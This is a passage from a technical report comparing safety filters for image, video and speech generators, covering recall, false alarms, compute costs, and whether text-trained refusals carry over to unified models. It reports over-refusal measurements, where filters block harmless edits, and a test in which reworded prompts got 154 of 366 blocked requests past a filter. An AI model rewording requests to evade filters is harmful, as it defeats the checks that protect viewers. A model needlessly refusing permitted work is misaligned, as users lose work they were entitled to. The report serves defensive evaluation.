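T2I-RiskyPrompt avoids the worst of this problem. Zhang and colleagues checked that each prompt produced the intended risk in newer generators, and they scored the filters by whether risky pictures got through. So the labels can't explain most of the gap in their test, and weak image filters probably explain more of it. But the selection of prompts still favored the prompt filters, because it kept requests that stated a risk and reliably produced it, and left out harmless prompts that produce harmful pictures, which only an output check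 can catch.

It also left out harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored a perfect 0% in the table. This matters especially for NSFW-T, which had a high false alarm rate in Kim and colleagues' dialect audit, even for standard American English.

Whether a test labels the prompts or the pictures can change the false alarm rate even more than it changes recall. In the tests for *InGuard*, a standard prompt classifier flagged 8.0% of the prompts labeled harmless, but between 35% and 47% of the prompts whose pictures came out safe, depending on the generator. The second rate is higher because that group includes many risky prompts for which the generator happened to produce harmless pictures. The first rate is more relevant to a provider that wants to refuse harmful requests, and the second to one that only wants to stop harmful pictures.

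Prompt labels can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly inappropriate prompts, and found that 36.3% of its prompts were safe or irrelevant to image safety. A filter that correctly passes one of these prompts is marked wrong in any study that relies on the original labels.

Recall figures are easier to compare when every filter is set to the same false alarm rate. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) used 300 harmless prompts to set each filter's threshold at a 5% false alarm rate, then measured recall on collections of nudity and violence prompts. At that rate, an open text classifier caught only about 25% of the harmful prompts for a generator called Z-Image, and Latent Guard averaged between 40% and 43% on several of the generators tested. In Jin and colleagues' test, an open text classifier caught 83.5% of harmful prompts but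 also flagged 14.6% of harmless ones. The test sets differ, but high recall from small prompt filters evidently depends in part on accepting many false alarms.

T2I-RiskyPrompt also shows that layers are not always as independent as OpenAI's. If the four open filters had missed prompts independently, about 2% of the prompts would have got past all of them and produced a risky picture. In fact, 8.9% did, only three percentage points fewer than with the word list alone. When a prompt had no obvious risky word, the other filters tended to miss the resulting picture too, so running several mediocre filters together did little to stop these pictures.

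### Harmless requests that the checks stop

OpenAI's best published evidence on over-blocking is now old. In March 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI scored the system on two measures: whether it avoided producing images that violated policy, and whether it avoided refusing requests that complied with policy. OpenAI first tested the prompt and output blocks alone, then added refusals by the chat model. A score of 1 is perfect:

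| Test set | Safety: blocks only | Safety: with chat refusals | Not over-refusing: blocks only | Not over-refusing: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by people | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Attacks generated automatically | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the attacks written by people, chat refusals improved the safety score by 1.6 points but worsened the over-refusal score by 8.5 points. Judged by this result alone, adding the layer was worthwhile only if the images it stopped were very harmful. On the real-world scenarios, the safety score improved by 0.3 points and the over-refusal score worsened by 0.3 points, which is a much more acceptable trade-off.

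The chat model decides before generation, so this is evidence about adding another prompt check. It does not show whether the existing false alarms came from the prompt blocks or the output blocks, because OpenAI tested the two together.

The difference between the rows probably comes from the harmless requests in each set. People trying to break a system write many requests that come close to violating the rules, and some of those turn out to be permitted. Most ordinary requests are clearly permitted.

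*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in image editing. The researchers paired 660 images, half of them safe, with nine editing instructions each, and sent them to editors from Google and OpenAI that were older than the companies' current models. Google's editor blocked 14.0% of the requests it should have allowed, and OpenAI's blocked 11.5%. On 200 everyday photographs, the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7%.

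These two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because the higher ones include requests to blur or tone down an unsafe image, and the everyday photographs had nothing to tone down. If we count only harmless edits to safe images, Yang and colleagues' results give false alarm rates of 10.9% for Google and 7.0% for OpenAI. The safe images in the main set came from categories such as violence and hate, so they resembled forbidden pictures more than the everyday photographs did. This seems to have tripled Google's false alarm rate and raised OpenAI's tenfold.

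Google's editor blocked 20.2% of requests to tone down an unsafe image, for example by hiding gore, and OpenAI's blocked 20.5%. They blocked requests to crop such an image or improve its quality only slightly more often, at 24.2% and 22.4% respectively. Wrongly blocking a request to tone down an image may leave the user with the more harmful version.

Some requests, at the other extreme, have no connection to anything forbidden. *AtelierEval* (2026) is a benchmark of how well people and language models write image prompts. One generator refused five of the 7,200 prompts written for the benchmark's tasks, and a filter built on GPT-5.2 flagged none of the finished images. Experts had designed the tasks to comply with content rules, so the public's requests would presumably be refused or flagged more often.

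High false alarm rates can also be deliberate. For the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children, and it trained a classifier to recognize them. In a test, the classifier caught 97% of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the images it flagged as photorealistic children showed something else. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, which meant refusing ordinary edits to some photographs of young-looking adults. That harm is small compared with the one OpenAI was trying to prevent.

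### What false alarm rates mean when harm is rare

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and 100 of them would produce a violating image. A prompt check with 77% recall, like OpenAI's in instant mode, catches 77 of the 100. If it also flags 8% of the harmless requests, it blocks 792 of the other 9,900, or about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

The 8% is InGuard's figure for a standard prompt classifier, measured on a test set that deliberately includes harmless prompts close to forbidden content. A live service would have fewer of these. GPT-4o's blocks had an over-refusal rate of 0.4% on real-world scenarios, and at that rate the check would stop about 40 harmless requests instead of 792. At the refusal rate in AtelierEval, it would stop seven. The 792 is therefore not a forecast for a real service, and a provider that wants one has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

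The example is still useful for comparing ways to combine two checks. Let the output check have 87.3% recall, like OpenAI's image layer, and a false alarm rate of 2.9%, like GPT-4o on Jin and colleagues' images. Assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for blocking | Violating requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt check flags it | 77 | 792 |
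| The output check flags it | 87 | 287 |
| Either check flags it | 97 | 1,056 |
| Both checks flag it | 67 | 23 |

With these numbers, a provider that adds the prompt check to the output check catches 10 more violating requests and blocks 769 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It clearly is for sexual images of children, but probably isn't for copyrighted cartoon characters. A provider could therefore block sexual images of children when either check flags them, and copyrighted characters only when both do.

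The last two rows depend on the two checks' false alarms being independent, which is doubtful. A request for a picture of a deep cut for a first-aid leaflet could set off both checks, since the prompt mentions a wound and the picture shows one. If many harmless requests are like that, blocking when either check flags a request stops fewer harmless requests than the table suggests, and blocking only when both flag it stops more.

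## What each check costs in time and computing

A provider that checks both the prompt and the output of every request needs computing power for both checks. An output check delays every user, because the service can't show a picture until the check finishes, but it wastes generation only on the pictures it withholds. A prompt check avoids that waste and need not add much delay. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of text classifiers made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, services can often run input checks alongside the main request but may have to delay content for output checks.

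If a prompt check takes 0.2 seconds and an image takes 22 seconds to generate, a service that starts both at once will finish the check when the image is about 1% complete. The check doesn't delay requests that pass, and each blocked request wastes only 0.2 seconds of generation.

Delays can also reveal how a system works. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) used differences in DALL·E's response times to infer that it ran filters at several stages.

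### When a prompt check pays for itself

Let G be the computing time needed to generate a picture, O the time for an output check, and P the time for a prompt check. Let b be the share of requests that the prompt check blocks. The average cost of a request is then

output check alone: G + O

prompt check first: P + (1 − b) × (G + O)

The prompt check pays for itself when

P < b × (G + O)

In tests by Taniguchi and colleagues, generating an image and running the quickest check on it took about 22 seconds with Qwen-Image and about 2 seconds with Z-Image-Turbo, a generator built for speed. If a prompt check blocks 1% of requests, it saves time overall only if it takes less than about 0.22 seconds per prompt with Qwen-Image, or about 0.02 seconds with Z-Image-Turbo.

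Latent Guard takes about a millisecond and passes both tests easily. Language models are slower. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed one at 0.04 seconds per prompt in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. At that speed, it would save at least as much time as it used on Qwen-Image, but on Z-Image-Turbo it would do so only if it blocked at least about 2% of requests. The comparison is rough because the timings come from different studies.

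Prompt checks therefore save less time and computing as generators get faster. If generating a picture and checking it together took 0.2 seconds, a prompt check that blocked 1% of requests would have to take less than 2 milliseconds to save time overall. The other arguments for prompt checks don't depend on the generator's speed.

Perversely, the formula also counts a false alarm as saving as much computing as a correct block. A filter that blocked 8% of requests, nearly all of them harmless, would appear to save eight times as much computing as one that blocked 1%. Some of that saving would disappear when users reworded their requests and tried again.

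Checking prompts before generation can save only a fairly small amount of computing. If a service withholds 1% of its pictures, even a perfect prompt check that used no computing itself would save only about 1% of the total. At 4 billion pictures a week, the service would avoid generating 40 million. But for most providers, the catch rate and the false alarm rate should matter more than this saving.

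A slow output check can raise the break-even time for a prompt check. Taniguchi and colleagues also sent finished pictures to GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. With Z-Image-Turbo, the verdict arrived after 25.7 seconds, and the check took more than 23 of them. If all of that time were computing that the provider paid for, the break-even time for a prompt check would rise from 0.02 to 0.26 seconds. Some of it was probably network and queueing time, which delays the user without occupying a processor. Still, providers are replacing small classifiers with models that reason about intent, and such a check could easily use more computing than a fast generator.

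### Looking at a picture before it is finished

A check partway through generation can stop the process early because the first denoising steps largely determine the image's layout. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports that the image largely keeps the features set in the early steps even when the prompt changes during later ones.

A typical check works like this:

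1. The generator runs as usual up to a chosen step.
2. The software uses the generator's latest prediction to estimate the clean image.
3. It either decodes the estimate into pixels for an ordinary classifier or passes the compressed form to a classifier trained on such data.
4. If the classifier's score is above a threshold, the software stops and skips the remaining steps. Otherwise the generator carries on.

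The estimate in step 2 takes only a little arithmetic. Taniguchi and colleagues and the Alibaba team behind *InGuard* both count t in the opposite direction from the flow formulas given earlier, so that t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the clean image. Let c be the clean image, ε the noise, and x the current mixture of the two:

x = t · c + (1 − t) · ε

The network predicts v = c − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. The distance still to go is 1 − t, so the software adds that much of v to the mixture:

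x + (1 − t) · v = t · c + (1 − t) · ε + (1 − t) · c − (1 − t) · ε = c

If a single number in the picture has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, then a quarter of the way from noise to clean, at t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The direction v is the clean value minus the noise value, 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Adding the remaining three quarters of v to the mixture gives the clean value, −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

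In a real run, the network doesn't have the clean image and has to predict v from the mixture. Early on, many different images could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the prediction is roughly an average of the directions to all of them. The estimate of the clean image is therefore blurry at first and sharpens as generation proceeds.

Even a blurry estimate is much more useful than the raw mixture. Taniguchi and colleagues' filter, EDGE-Shield, did no better than guessing on the raw mixture from Z-Image-Turbo for the first three of nine steps, but it worked from the first step when given the estimate. On Qwen-Image, which takes 50 steps, the estimate helped noticeably only between steps 20 and 30. One likely reason is that a generator with only nine steps has to determine more of the picture in each one.

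### How much sooner the verdict comes

EDGE-Shield compares the estimated picture with reference images of protected people and works, using the method described earlier for finished pictures. The table shows its results alongside those of checks that waited for the finished picture. The table leaves out GPT-4o mini because of its network delays.

| | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| When EDGE-Shield looks | Step 1 of 9 | Step 25 of 50 |
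| Time to its verdict | 0.45 seconds | 12.1 seconds |
| Time to a verdict on the finished picture | 2.1 to 2.5 seconds | 22.0 to 23.8 seconds |
| EDGE-Shield's accuracy score | 0.857 | 0.844 |
| Best score on the finished picture | 0.841 | 0.831 |

The accuracy score is the same kind of measure as in the Latent Guard tests, where guessing gives 0.5. EDGE-Shield did slightly better than the best check on finished pictures, so checking a picture before it is finished need not reduce accuracy much on this task. The two checks used different models, so the result doesn't show that unfinished pictures are easier to judge.

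The task was fairly easy, though. For each protected person or work, Taniguchi and colleagues used one matching prompt and one unrelated prompt. A live service would also receive requests for lookalikes and parodies, which are harder to tell from the protected original. Even in this test, scores for artistic style were clearly weak, between 0.62 and 0.65 depending on the image encoder. Two pictures in the same style can show different things, and Taniguchi and colleagues found that their similarity measure separates styles less well than faces or characters.

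The time needed to reach a verdict stayed nearly constant as the list of references grew from 10 to 140, because the software stores the encoded references. Checks that compare the new picture with each reference separately took longer as the list grew.

The faster result mostly benefits the provider, because a user whose picture passes still has to wait for the remaining steps. The user saves time only if the early check replaces the one at the end, but then the provider can no longer check for details that appear late, such as small lettering.

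### What InGuard saves

*InGuard* adds a mid-generation check to the prompt check and prompt adjustment described earlier. Classifiers attached to the encoders of five generators flagged between 3.80% and 6.56% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.01% and 13.08% for two separate prompt classifiers. The attached classifiers were also much smaller, with 6 to 16 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead of 182 and 282 million. But most of the encoders have 4 billion parameters or more, so the reduction is small compared with the whole system.

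For the mid-generation check, the Alibaba team trained a classifier that takes the estimated clean image in compressed form as input, which avoids running the decoder. The check runs once, at or slightly before the halfway point of generation. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.26 to 1.71 points lower than that of a classifier applied to the finished image. Stopping a request at this point avoids 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps.

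These percentages apply only to requests that the check stops, since the others run to the end. In the team's test, around half of the pictures would have been unsafe without safeguards, so the check could often save work. On a service where it stopped 1% of requests, each halfway through, it would cut total steps by 0.5%.

The percentages also count steps rather than seconds. They leave out the time the classifier adds to every request that reaches generation, and the time spent adjusting risky prompts, which involves running the text encoder again for every token in the user's request. The team says its figures don't establish how much faster the system would be.

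The benefit for ordinary users may be larger. A conventional pair of checks, one on the prompt and one on the finished picture, blocked or changed the meaning of between 9.3% and 10.6% of harmless requests. With *InGuard* the figure fell to between 2.6% and 4.5%, while the share of requests that ended safely stayed the same or rose slightly.

The experiment can't show which component caused the improvement. *InGuard* also generally required a higher risk score than the conventional system before it blocked a prompt outright, and it tried to adjust many of the rest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from blocking fewer prompts rather than from checking images earlier.

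### Savings in seconds

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* reports measured times, which *InGuard* does not. Its method uses classifier-free guidance, a common technique in which the generator runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and uses the difference to follow the prompt more closely. The researchers record a summary of this difference, measured inside the network, at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and give the three summaries to a simple classifier. If the classifier's score is too high, the method stops the request after step 15.

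Stopping there skips 35 steps, or 70% of them. The researchers measured these times on one consumer graphics card:

| Generator | Full generation | Stopped after step 15 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.7 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 70.6% |
| SDXL | 6.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 71.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.2 seconds | 8.2 seconds | 61.4% |
| Z-Image | 62.4 seconds | 23.5 seconds | 62.2% |

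The share of time saved is close to the share of steps skipped for the first two generators, but eight or nine percentage points lower for the other two. Counting skipped steps therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the time saved, though it can overstate it.

With the false alarm rate set to 5%, the method caught between 92.4% and 95.8% of harmful prompts on average, depending on the generator. At step 5 alone it caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts, so a provider could skip 90% of the steps and miss somewhat more harmful prompts. These figures count prompts, whether or not they would have produced a harmful picture. In that respect the method is like a prompt check, except that it has to run part of the generator first.

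Checks can also wrongly block harmless prompts that look a lot like harmful ones. On 1,600 such prompts, the method flagged 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Latent Guard flagged 16.4% and 14.2%, and an ordinary text classifier flagged 38.4%. The text classifier was at a disadvantage because the researchers adapted the trainable methods to 200 examples from the same collection and used the others, including the text classifier, as released.

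### The price of looking

Every request pays for a mid-generation check, but only the stopped ones save anything. Let M be the cost of one look and s the share of generation already complete. If the provider keeps its output check as well, the look pays for itself when

M < b × ((1 − s) × G + O)

where b is now the share of requests that the mid-generation check stops. With a 22-second generator, a look at the halfway point and 1% of requests stopped, the break-even time is about 0.11 seconds. If a prompt check has already removed three-quarters of that 1%, it falls to less than 0.03 seconds.

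A slow decoder could use up the whole saving. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, replaced the usual decoder with a much simpler one:

picture = W · z + b

Here z is the compressed image, and W and b are numbers that the software learns by imitating the full decoder (this b is not the share of requests). The resulting picture is only 128 pixels wide, but its content is recognizable, and 100 examples were enough to train the decoder. The simple decoder reduced conversion time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and peak memory use by more than 97%. It also lets one classifier serve several generators, because each generator gets its own small decoder and the classifier always receives an ordinary picture.

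*InGuard* needs a separate classifier trained in advance for each generator. The team used up to 50,000 requests to train one, with a full run of the generator for each request. At the measured speeds of 5 to 28 seconds per picture, 50,000 runs take about 69 to 390 hours on one processor. The team needed fewer generated pictures when it first trained the classifier on compressed photographs, which take at most 0.4 seconds each to prepare. With this step, 5,000 generated pictures gave about the same accuracy on Z-Image-Turbo as 20,000 did without it.

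All of these methods need access to the generator's internal numbers while it is running. The company that runs the generator has that access. Anyone who downloads an open model has it too, but can also remove the check. A developer who buys pictures through an interface such as OpenAI's lacks that access and can check only the prompt, any previews, and the finished picture.

### What moderation services charge

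A provider can use another company's moderation service instead of running its own checks. OpenAI's moderation model is free, so for a small service the main drawback may be the delay. Microsoft charges per 1,000 images and per 1,000 text records, with each record holding up to 1,000 characters. Its free tier includes 5,000 images and 5,000 text records a month.

Under this scheme, checking a typical prompt uses one text record and checking its picture uses one image, so each check uses one unit, although Microsoft sets separate rates for the two. Microsoft's *Azure AI Services*, a price list for China, lists a related service that captions a picture or reads the text in it. The price is 9.54 yuan per 1,000 pictures (about one hundredth of a yuan each), falling to 3.82 yuan per 1,000 after the first million. A consistency check or a search for offensive lettering could begin with captioning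 or text reading.

Microsoft's pricing table for its safety service has no separate rate for video or audio, but a customer could check a video as a series of still images. Sampling twice a second produces 120 images per minute of video, so the free monthly allowance of 5,000 images would cover about 42 minutes. The free monthly allowance of 5,000 text records would cover 5,000 prompts, however long the videos they produced.

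### Video that plays while the generator is still working

For a single picture, an output check adds only its own running time to the wait. Some video generators work in short chunks and show each one as soon as it is ready. If the service checks the whole video before showing any of it, the viewer loses the benefit of streaming.

Cao and colleagues tested a generator that makes a five-second clip in seven chunks, at about 1.87 seconds per chunk. A video-reading model takes 0.32 seconds to check one. With n chunks, a generation time of g per chunk and a checking time of c per chunk, the wait before the first frame is

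check the whole clip: n × (g + c)

check each chunk: g + c

A viewer would wait about 15 seconds for a check of this whole clip, or about 2.2 seconds for a check of its first chunk. If the clip were three times as long, the wait for the full check would rise to 46 seconds, while the wait for the first-chunk check would stay the same.

The catch is that a service can't take back a chunk that it has already shown. Cao and colleagues therefore measure how many harmful frames a viewer sees before the system stops the video. These are the averages for clips of 81 frames made from harmful prompts:

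| Check | Harmful frames shown | Checking time per clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 |
| Language model on the prompt | 0 | 0.04 seconds |
| Image classifiers on 2 frames a second | 12.10 | 2.24 seconds |
| Image classifiers on every frame | 9.36 | 4.55 seconds |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.85 seconds |
| Video model on suspicious chunks only | 2.35 | 0.56 seconds |

The image classifiers took longer than the video model and still missed more. They judge each frame separately, so they can miss a harmful sequence such as a person stepping over a railing.

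In the last row, a small classifier reads the generator's internal numbers for every chunk, which takes about 2 milliseconds, and calls the video model only when something looks suspicious. Choosing chunks at random, with about the same number of calls, left 37.20 harmful frames. The classifier is therefore good at selecting chunks for the video model to check. Over a clip three times as long, the same checking budget left 8.78 harmful frames, compared with 2.09 when the video model checked every chunk.

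The video model also helped label the frames as harmful, which could have biased the results in its favor. Cao and colleagues tested for this by having people judge 70 complete clips. The ranking stayed the same under those judgments, with the number of harmful frames shown falling from 48.6 without a check to 3.1 with the selective method and 1.2 with the video model on every chunk.

The prompt check has the best result in the table and takes almost no time or computing, but every harmful prompt in this test explicitly named the harmful content. Cao and colleagues then had the filter's own model reword the requests it had blocked, and 154 of the 366 got past the filter. Viewers of the resulting clips saw an average of 14.93 harmful frames. Checking every chunk with the video model reduced that average to 1.67.

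Streaming also lets a user change the request while the video is playing, so a service that checks only the opening prompt misses later instructions. When users switched to a harmful request partway through, the selective method reduced harmful frames only from 10.93 to 6.63, because the generator's internal numbers still reflected the harmless opening. Running the video model on every chunk reduced them to 1.48. A provider could also check each new instruction as it arrives, which would add about 0.04 seconds each time.

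Other video generators refine the whole clip at once, so they can't stream it during generation, but stopping early is more useful. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a check that takes 39.2 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time of one denoising step. Each step therefore takes at least about 4 seconds, and a 50-step clip takes more than three minutes. The clip's final quality was largely predictable after about 10 steps, so stopping there would save more than two and a half minutes. This check detects poor quality, not harm, and a brief harmful event may be harder to predict than a badly drawn clip.

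### Speech

A voice service that checks its whole output before playing it can also keep users waiting a long time. If the service generates speech at twice playback speed, the user waits at least 30 seconds for a one-minute answer.

The closest tested methods come from chatbots that display text as they write it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a check that reads each completed sentence while the chatbot continues writing, and releases only the sentences that pass. This could suit speech well, because people talk slowly. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say, and the software can generate and check the next one in that time. Only the first sentence would add a noticeable delay.

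Waiting for a full sentence may still be too slow for an assistant that has to answer at once. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates from the beginning of an answer whether the rest is likely to be harmful. The system can then stop the answer before any harmful words appear, but it may also cut off some answers that would never have become harmful. *Kelp* (2025) reads the language model's internal numbers as the model writes and adds less than half a millisecond of delay.

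All three methods judge text. A voice service that writes its answer before speaking it could use them to check the words with little extra time or computing, but their timings don't show how much delay checking the audio itself would add.

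## Why safety training in text does not carry over to images, speech and video

Most of the checks described so far are separate software that someone has to run alongside the generator. A model that declined harmful requests itself would keep that protection even when people downloaded it and ran it themselves. Companies already use training called text alignment to make language models decline or safely redirect harmful requests in their written answers. A unified multimodal model writes and draws with the same network, so there is some reason to hope that text alignment covers both. For example, a network that has learned not to explain how to build a bomb might also decline to draw a diagram showing how.

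### The same requests in text and in pictures

In March 2026, Lee and colleagues tested that hope with UniSAFE, the benchmark described earlier for harmless inputs that combine into harmful pictures. Its 6,802 cases also include requests for text. Three models judged the outputs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table shows the average share of cases in which they found the output unsafe:

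| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combination of two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Picture edited over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text from text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text from a picture of written instructions | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text from a picture and a question | 12.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-5 produced unsafe pictures about four times as often as unsafe text. Its unsafe rate was higher still when it edited pictures, and highest when it combined two pictures. Gemini did worse on both kinds of editing but not on combinations. Nine of the ten open unified models that could produce both text and pictures also had a higher unsafe rate for pictures, usually by 10 to 17 percentage points.

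However, the picture and text tasks differ in more than the type of output. Lee and colleagues built the text tasks from 1,226 instructions unrelated to the descriptions behind the picture tasks, and used a different list of harms. One picture category covers threats without gore, such as a cook threatening a colleague with a kitchen knife. Models did especially badly in this category, but such scenes are common in films and a provider might well allow them. Some of the gap between the picture and text results may therefore exist because UniSAFE's policy is stricter than the providers' own.

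UniSAFE also disguises its text requests as ordinary tasks, such as drafting a phishing email for a security course, while its text-to-image prompts describe the forbidden scene fairly openly. The disguise should have made the text requests harder to refuse, so it can't explain why GPT-5 was safer in text.

The Gemini figures come from two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made the pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text, so they can't show whether one model's training carried over from text to pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the judges, which turns out to matter a lot:

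| Judge | Gemini: unsafe pictures | Gemini: unsafe text | GPT-5: unsafe pictures | GPT-5: unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.4% | 22.6% | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.9% | 52.3% | 28.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7% | 34.3% | 23.4% | 4.2% |

The other two judges' averages for Gemini are 43.3% for both pictures and text, so Gemini's whole gap depends on its judgments of its own answers. This isn't necessarily favoritism, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also more lenient than GPT-5 nano toward other models' text. But people who rated a smaller sample gave Gemini's text a higher average risk (1.69) than its pictures (1.42), on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 3 (high-risk output).

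GPT-5's gap is much more convincing because all three judges and the human raters found it. But it may not apply to current products, as OpenAI alone has released Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 since UniSAFE appeared.

### Refusal as a habit of writing

A language model writes one token at a time, and its refusals usually start with familiar phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Safety training makes those openings very likely after a harmful request, and the rest of the refusal follows. An image generator has no equivalent opening. It could draw a blank canvas or something harmless, but training on written answers never rewards it for this.

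For example, Janus-Pro, an open unified model, produces exactly 576 image tokens for every picture, one for each cell of a 24-by-24 grid. None of these tokens can be a word, so the model cannot refuse once it starts generating an image.

Peng and colleagues counted refusals in Uni-SafeBench, which grades outputs for both contextual and intrinsic safety. These are the results for six open unified models on 630 malicious requests for text and 390 for pictures:

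| Model | Text requests refused | Picture requests refused | Text outputs safe | Pictures safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 51.9% | 0% | 89.4% | 65.9% |
| Tar-1.5B | 50.3% | 0% | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| Harmon | 42.7% | 0% | 79.7% | 72.3% |
| Janus-Pro | 39.8% | 0% | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| Emu3 | 2.1% | 0% | 17.3% | 70.8% |
| JanusFlow | 1.4% | 0% | 16.2% | 76.2% |

Four of these models refused a large share of the text requests, but none refused any picture requests. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' design, which separates generating images from answering in text and so makes it difficult to refuse. The lack of picture refusals is therefore better evidence of a missing refusal mechanism than of what the models learned about harm.

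The six models refused none of the prompts, so the safe pictures were most likely the result of poor image generation. A weak generator often leaves out the harmful part of a prompt, just as it leaves out other details. JanusFlow had the largest share of safe pictures and the lowest score on a separate test of image generation, while Show-o2 had the smallest share and the highest score.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 stopped some image requests, but Lee and colleagues found that software filters blocked all of these. When asked for text, GPT-5 mostly refused in its own words, while filters produced most of Gemini's refusals. GPT-5's results are consistent with the idea that refusal is a behavior tied to writing text, but they don't prove it, because we can't tell whether the model would have refused the requests that filters blocked first.

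Text refusals can prevent unsafe images if the model can write text before it generates an image. GPT-4o's chat refusals worked this way and slightly improved its safety scores. Janus-Pro cannot refuse in text once it starts generating an image's 576 tokens.

### What learning to draw does to refusals in text

Training a language model to generate pictures can also weaken its refusals in writing. Peng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, with Tar-7B and Bagel, two unified models built from it. They gave all three models 630 harmful requests in plain text and examined the probabilities that each model assigned to the first token of its answer:

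| | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of refusal tokens | 94.2% | 17.3% | 0.0018% |
| Probability of the most likely token | 97.1% | 85.7% | 28.7% |
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Refusal margin | +7.5 | −6.4 | −11.9 |
| Text outputs safe | 98.1% | 66.0% | 51.4% |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and it is 0 when one token is certain. The refusal margin is positive when refusal tokens are more likely than the alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B would begin a refusal about 94% of the time, and Bagel about once in 56,000 times. The requests contained no images, so trouble interpreting images can't explain the difference.

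The first token is only a rough guide to the rest of the answer. Bagel almost never began with a refusal, but about half of its answers were safe. The judging model detected explicit refusals in only 27.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, compared with the 94.2% in the table. The two methods evidently count different things as refusals, so the drop from one model to the next is more informative than any single percentage.

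The loss also varies a lot between models, which suggests that developers can limit it. Show-o2 starts from the same language model as Tar-7B and Bagel, but 89.4% of its text outputs were safe, only nine percentage points fewer than for Qwen2.5-7B. Chameleon, a unified model with safety training of its own, reached 99.8%. It achieved this partly by refusing readily, and its usefulness score on questions about images was the lowest of any model tested. Its image generation was unavailable, so the test doesn't show whether it would refuse image requests as readily.

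This erosion helps explain why some unified models are unsafe in every medium, but it can't explain GPT-5's results, because GPT-5 remained fairly safe in text and still produced many unsafe pictures.

### Recognizing harm and producing it anyway

A model may produce a harmful picture because it can't recognize the harm, or because recognizing it has no effect on what it draws. Lee and colleagues tried to separate these cases with a self-awareness score. They asked each model whether its own output was unsafe and compared its answer with an outside judge's verdict:

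self-awareness score = outputs on which the model and judge agree ÷ all outputs

Many of the models scored around 60% while producing a lot of unsafe output. Lee and colleagues conclude that models sometimes recognize harm internally but fail to prevent it.

The self-awareness score is weak evidence for this conclusion. Suppose the judge considers 60 of a model's 100 outputs unsafe. A model that calls all 100 unsafe agrees with the judge 60 times and scores 60%. A model that correctly identifies 36 of the unsafe outputs and 24 of the safe ones gets the same score, even though it missed 24 unsafe outputs and the first model missed none. GPT-5 had the lowest average risk rating but also a low self-awareness score.

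*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* describes a classifier that can usually detect a harmful prompt from an image generator's internal numbers. Without the classifier, the generator finishes the image anyway. The generator therefore contains usable information about the harm, but nothing in it uses that information to stop generation.

### Policies written for text

Even if a model applied its text rules to pictures, many of them wouldn't fit. Under UniSAFE's policies, forgery includes invented citations and fake official emails in text, and passports and diplomas with convincing seals in pictures. Malware appears only in the text policy, and using someone's likeness to sell goods appears only in the picture policy. Peng and colleagues left psychological manipulation out of their picture requests because it depends on a gradual exchange that a still image can rarely convey.

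OpenAI ran into this problem with Images 2.0 and wrote a variant of its text policy on biological risk to cover images. It tested its safety monitor on 772 images in that risk category and found recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems.

The system card doesn't give either figure or the number of harmless images in the test, which also affects precision. Still, the result suggests that a monitor can handle this kind of harm about as well in pictures as in text once someone has rewritten the policy and built a new test. The monitor is separate from the image model, but a developer who wanted the image model itself to refuse would also have to define what it should refuse to draw.

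### Where safety has carried over

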